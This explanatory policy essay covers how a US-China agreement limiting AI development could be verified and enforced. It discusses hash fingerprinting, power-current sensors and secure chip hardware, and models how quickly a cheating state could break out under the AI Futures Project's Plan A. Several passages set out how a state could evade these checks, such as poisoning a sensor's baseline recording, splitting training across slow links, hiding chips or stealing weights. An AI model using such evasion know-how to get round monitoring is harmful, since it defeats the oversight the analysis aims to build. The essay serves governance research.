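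*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would let inspectors collect evidence without reading it. The device would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator could watch the line to make sure they received nothing else. Later, inspectors could pick some hashes and require the operator to show the matching data to a trusted facility. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 records at random would find at least one false one 96 percent of the time.

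Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it harder to get the results of a secret run out of the building, but would not directly prevent the run. It also depends on physical monitoring of the site to ensure that no unmonitored cable or transmitter carries data out.

Other methods are at the laboratory stage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded how the current varied while the chip was idle or answering requests. A program that had learned only these patterns then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The sensor has no access to the model or its data.

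Kimpson tested one chip and a very small model. At the false alarm rate in that test, inspectors who monitored 100,000 chips separately would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could respond only when many chips raised an alarm together, but this experiment can't show how well that would work. The method also relies on a recording of normal work. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the program could miss later training with no sign that it had failed.

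Kimpson also reviews two 2026 experiments, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari. Their programs learned from examples of training and were 97 and 98 percent accurate on ordinary work, but did much worse against some disguises that were not in those examples. No experiment so far shows that these sensors could still work against a government that had years to study them.

### Hardware that both sides would have to trust

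A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

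A flexHEG could report that a chip was following the rules without revealing anything else. Rivals would then have to trust the device instead of an inspector. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security chips are probably not secure enough, and that a government might suspect a hidden weakness in any design it had not helped create. They suggest the two sides design the device together and justify each choice to each other. Each side could also build the protective case for the other's chips, since it would want that case to be hard to open.

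Both sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand finished devices very thoroughly. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance would be more than 99 percent with 5,000 compromised devices, but less than 10 percent with 100. Sampling is therefore a fairly good defence against a large secret cluster, but a poor one against the theft of a model, which might require only one compromised device.

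A device that can stop a chip is riskier than one that only reports, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc disable the other's chips during a crisis. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to authorise a training run together. The designers of such a system would also have to decide what happens if one party doesn't reply.

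### People who know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can expose secret research that no sensor on a chip would detect. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. They also suggest sting operations in which officials pretend to buy or sell smuggled chips.

If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one of them did so that year. But a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its first senior defector reached the West only in 1989, 17 years after the country signed the ban on such weapons.

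Interviews can also reveal more than a government wants to share. An engineer questioned about violations could disclose a legal training method worth billions of dollars, and a rival could use the interviews to recruit spies. Limiting the questions to chips and their use would reduce this danger but make secret research harder to find.

### What could defeat the checks

As algorithms improve, a cheat needs fewer chips. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, a system that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to build would take about an eighth as many two years from now. A cheat could then build it on the 10,000 hidden chips in about five weeks instead of ten months. The parties could lower the limit, but they would then have to count chips more accurately.

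Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as limits get lower. But if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. After that, the hidden stock could not grow, and it would gradually shrink as old chips failed. This is a good reply if the first count of chips is nearly complete, but a state that expected an agreement could start hiding chips before the count.

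A party could also cheat by splitting a training run among many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI chose that speed because it is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any home's internet connection. Small sites could still train a model together over slower links, although less efficiently.

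*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that using distributed training to secretly train a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would cost about $441 million. Most companies would find it difficult to hide that much spending, but the United States or China could do so much more easily. Investigators could look for the purchases and then inspect suspected sites at short notice. They would need to visit several sites at once, because some methods let a training run continue when one site drops out. No single tool would defeat a determined state, according to the paper.

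A thief who steals a model's weights does not have to train it. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes if each uses two bytes. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in just over four minutes, so a bandwidth limit designed to stop joint training would not stop theft. Much slower connections and better security would help. Even after a successful theft, the thief would still need chips to run the model for many users.

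The thief could also train the stolen model further. Scher and colleagues would ban additional training above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, but 1,000 hidden H100s could reach that limit in three days. Counting chips therefore protects much less once a dangerous model exists.

Governments may worry most that inspectors will steal their secrets. The best proposals address this by measuring one thing and hiding the rest, as the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory did. An electrical current sensor or a record of hashes would do this, but somebody has to install the equipment and check that nobody has bypassed it. A rival can learn which buildings to attack even from a count of chips.

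The tools available now suit an agreement that counts chips, switches many of them off or sets a high limit. A strict limit that lets companies keep using their chips would need equipment that engineers haven't yet built or tested against a hostile government. The United States and China could start building and testing it before agreeing to any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. A joint test on a few ordinary chips, with no valuable model on them, would expose little and would show both governments how easily their own engineers could fool the equipment.

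## Would there be time to answer cheating on an AI agreement?

Equipment that exposes a secret training run is useful only if the other government can still do something about it. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits, made to gain a decisive lead. Gan calls the time a state has to act on one the response window. If detection takes *D* months, the response takes another *ℓ* months to carry out, and the cheat needs *T* months to overtake, the response comes in time only when

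*D* + *ℓ* < *T*.

Better verification shortens *D* and better enforcement shortens *ℓ*, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. But if *T* is very short, neither will be enough.

American officials working out how to verify the START treaty in 1989 divided the problem in a similar way. In their assessment, which Gan cites, they distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

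### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, a detailed proposal that depends on this window. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

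In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies keep training better models below a ceiling that the two countries raise together. In 2035 the companies pause at the level of top human experts and use AI systems of that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe, before resuming in 2040.

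Developers would also have to publish what happens in their research data centres in real time, but customers' use of AI would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits because a company could do a month of prohibited work between visits.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the large open data centres could probably do it in a few months, so an unrestricted race should be more worrying than the hidden cluster. This is a good argument for having an agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement easier to enforce.

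Kokotajlo worries more about the agreement breaking down after several years. Two countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because they would have far more chips.

### How quickly a follower catches up

Gan turned this worry into a model and used Plan A as the test case. One country leads and the other follows. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's published work, products and leaked methods. Let *G*<sub>0</sub> be the gap when the leader pauses, *a* the follower's own progress each month, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month through diffusion. If the follower secretly keeps going and *a* stays constant, it catches up after

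*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*<sub>0</sub>/*a*).

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But by the time it has closed half the gap, it has only half as much left to learn from the leader, and its speed has fallen to about 10 points a month. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, so a leader that pauses with a six-month lead has more than six months before the follower catches up.

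Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements, not measurements. In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its AI models improve and its compute grows.

Compute keeps growing during the pause because the agreement stops research but not the construction of data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the same programme could work twice as fast a year later. If the follower complies for a year and then cheats, it catches up in 8.61 months. If it complies for two years first, it needs only 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, so a government that watched only the models would not notice that it had less time to respond.

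### Frequent enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a state that was cheating, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of exposing it in time is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. With the payoffs from Gan's prisoners' dilemma, the cheat gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race. Compliance is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, which both sides pay in advance. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

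*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

Gan's "breakout temptation", 0.383, compares what a cheating state gains by escaping punishment (2.2) with what a state gains by cooperating instead of racing (1.5).

The second condition is that monitoring must leave both sides better off than if they had no agreement. In Gan's model, monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while cooperation raises it by 1.5. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month, which is one every 18 months. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

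| Months of compliance before cheating | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but they would have to spend more on monitoring than the agreement was worth to them.

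Deterrence is weak even at the start. The cheapest monitoring that removes the incentive to cheat would take an average of 31 months to expose cheating that needs only 12 months to succeed. If the two governments spent their entire gain from cooperating on monitoring, they would have only a 49 percent chance of catching the cheating in time. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would cost each side 5.2, more than three times its gain.

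### What moves the date

Small changes to the example can move the date by a year or rule out an agreement altogether.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both sides would support the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
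| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The two are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at month 31.8. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, so after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

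Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a compliant pause by about a third. In the example, where that risk is 10 percent, this raises the payoff of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and the two sides can afford more monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is long enough. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but this might add little to the cost if they could do it on the same visits.

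Rivals of similar strength have less time to answer cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, so an agreement would be possible at the start.

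If the two countries are level, a cheat moves ahead immediately, so the window depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Let that lead be the progress a full-speed programme makes in the first *Δ* months, let *d* be how long the pause has lasted, and let *γ* be the growth rate of research speed. The window is then

*w* = (1/*γ*) ln[1 + (e<sup>*γΔ*</sup> − 1)e<sup>−*γd*</sup>].

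If *Δ* is 12 months, the formula gives a window that shrinks from 12 months at the start to 3.9 months after two years, about one month after four years and 16 days after five. The four-year result agrees with Kokotajlo's rough figure for 2033, but this is weak confirmation because Gan borrowed several other inputs from Kokotajlo's group.

This is a serious problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. Its openness is also meant to let other countries catch up, so the United States and China would probably be close to equal by 2035. Plan A also pauses at a more dangerous point than Gan's example, which freezes AI when it can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A waits until AI matches top human experts, a stage at which research in Gan's model is ten times as fast with the same compute.

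### Hidden chips and seized data centres

The cheating government Gan describes runs a full national research programme that monitoring may take years to expose. That would be hard to do under Plan A. If inspectors had located 98.5 percent of the chips, a government cheating in secret would have only the remaining 1.5 percent to work with, so its progress would be slow. To move quickly, it would have to cheat openly, using chips the inspectors knew about.

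By Gan's square-root rule, a secret programme with 1.5 percent of the usual research compute would work at about 12 percent of the usual speed. If a 12-month lead were decisive between equals, such a programme would need about 38 months to gain one, provided its hidden stock of chips grew as fast as everyone else's. If the stock didn't grow at all, it would need nearly 12 years. Tracking new chips from the factory stops the secret programme from speeding up, so it matters more than finding every old chip.

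A government could instead expel the auditors and use its declared data centres to develop AI as fast as it can. Its rival would know at once, so more inspections would add almost nothing. But the rival might have only weeks to respond, so it would need to have planned its response beforehand and kept its own programme ready to restart. Keeping a programme ready also makes it easier to cheat, so each side's precaution could alarm the other.

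The size of the hidden stock could also matter less than these figures suggest. In the discussion of Plan A after the AI Futures Project announcement, one commenter objected that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter proposed restricting publication, which could delay this. But another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the discovery and could secretly use it. Scher and colleagues think their stricter halt would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they also think new development methods could weaken it.

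### How far to trust the dates

Gan's paper is a preprint by one economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra and then checked all of its output. The main results are easy to reproduce from the stated inputs, but the payoffs are only illustrative, and the monitoring cost of 27 isn't based on the price of any real equipment. The AI Futures Project expects the initial verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, monitoring may be much cheaper than Gan assumes.

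But Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the transparency-security trade-off. A government that feared exposing its military systems might accept much less monitoring, or none. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. A government that worried about false alarms would want more time to check the evidence, which would leave less time to respond.

The results change drastically with higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project puts the risk from full-speed development at 75 percent. At that level, the leader's threat to restart isn't believable until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, so both sides would support the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk were 25 percent, the threat would be believable immediately, but cooperation would be worth so little that support would end after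 a few days. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend support to month 5.3.

The 18.9-month figure also applies only if the follower is the one that cheats. Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If a 12-month lead were decisive and the leader's compute kept growing too, support would end at month 12.4.

Even within 18.9 months, both governments will race if each expects the other to, although they have accepted monitoring and would prefer to pause. However, Gan analyses a single decision at each review date, and the prospect of repeated renewals could make the agreement last longer.

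Gan's central result is that a breakout takes less time each year as long as a potential cheater's compute keeps growing and the limit on capability stays fixed. This result is more robust than any of the dates.

### When a temporary lead is not decisive

Gan counts the follower as having won once it passes the paused leader, but the follower might not stay ahead. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the 36-month pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but after that it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be. After restarting, the leader still reaches the level of top human experts first, at month 39.6.

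The breakout would then matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead, perhaps to disable the leader's data centres or steal its models, without provoking a nuclear attack. The United States and China would still have their nuclear weapons after a breakout, so a lead of a few months would not necessarily let either dictate terms to the other.

A breakout by the leader is more worrying than one by the follower, because the leader does most of its own research and would keep extending its lead. If the United States is ahead, China has more reason to ask for a long response window, although the American debate is mostly about Chinese cheating.

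### The time that nuclear agreements allowed

Nuclear inspectors also have to consider response time. Under the main non-proliferation agreements, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check these declarations, as Baker (2023) described in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its timetable for detecting cheating on how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, of spent reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

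The 2015 agreement with Iran went further by lengthening the time available to respond to cheating. Before the agreement, Iran would have needed two or three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The negotiators capped its centrifuges and its stockpile so that it would need at least a year. After the United States left and Iran exceeded the caps, the time needed fell, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put it at about 12 days.

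Centrifuges affected Iran's breakout time much as chips affect breakout time in Gan's model. Counting centrifuges would not have been enough, because breakout time would still have shrunk as their number grew, even if the count was perfectly accurate. But Iran's one-year breakout time was only the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer, and one bomb would not have overpowered the United States.

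The United States and the Soviet Union had still more time. If one side had hidden a few hundred missiles, the other could still have retaliated, especially from submarines at sea, so it could have spent months judging the evidence and years building up a response. An AI agreement could allow a similar delay only if a lead in AI couldn't defeat the other side's retaliatory forces either.

### Terms that lengthen the window

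The most direct remedy is to limit the growth of compute. Gan's formula for equal rivals shows how much difference this could make. Throughout the table, the decisive lead is fixed at the progress a full-speed programme would make in 12 months if compute doubled every six months.

| How often compute doubles | Window at the start (months) | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 12.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
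| Every year | 14.0 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Never | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

If compute doubled every year, the window would stay longer than Gan's 6.89 months for about 28 months, compared with 12.4 months in the original case. If compute stopped growing, the window would not shrink unless better algorithms took the place of extra chips.

The researcher Tom Davidson has suggested an alternative to Plan A that would let software improve while restricting compute, so that a breakdown of the agreement would not free up a huge stock of new chips. Kokotajlo called this "very reasonable". In the online discussion, a participant who favoured a similar approach thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but gave no calculation. The main drawback is that a cap on chips would reduce the wealth available to share, and Plan A wins support partly by letting AI make everyone much richer.

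Plan A would let compute grow but make the new data centres easy to destroy. The chips could be built to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would lose the compute they had added since signing it. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the threat of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that both sides would agree to the methods in advance.

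A government that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the government supports people with a dividend from AI's output. A president would have to risk that income to punish a breach that might turn out to be harmless. Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might let a breach pass if they thought it would probably be safe. He wants the penalty to harm the country that imposes it too, so that nobody uses it over a trade dispute, but that harm also makes the threat harder to believe.

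Negotiators could also change the timetable. Suppose a state starts cheating one year into Gan's pause, and inspectors find out ten months later. The inspectors would have met a one-year standard for detection, but the cheat would have caught up after 8.61 months. The agreement could require faster detection each year, or schedule the pause to end before the catch-up time became too short.

The leader could lengthen the window without the follower's consent. In Gan's model, halving diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. IFP recommends measures of both kinds, including stronger controls on chipmaking equipment and action against "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's. But Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, because they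 encourage smuggling. If Beijing doesn't know where all of China's chips are, it can't prove to Washington that none are in a secret project.
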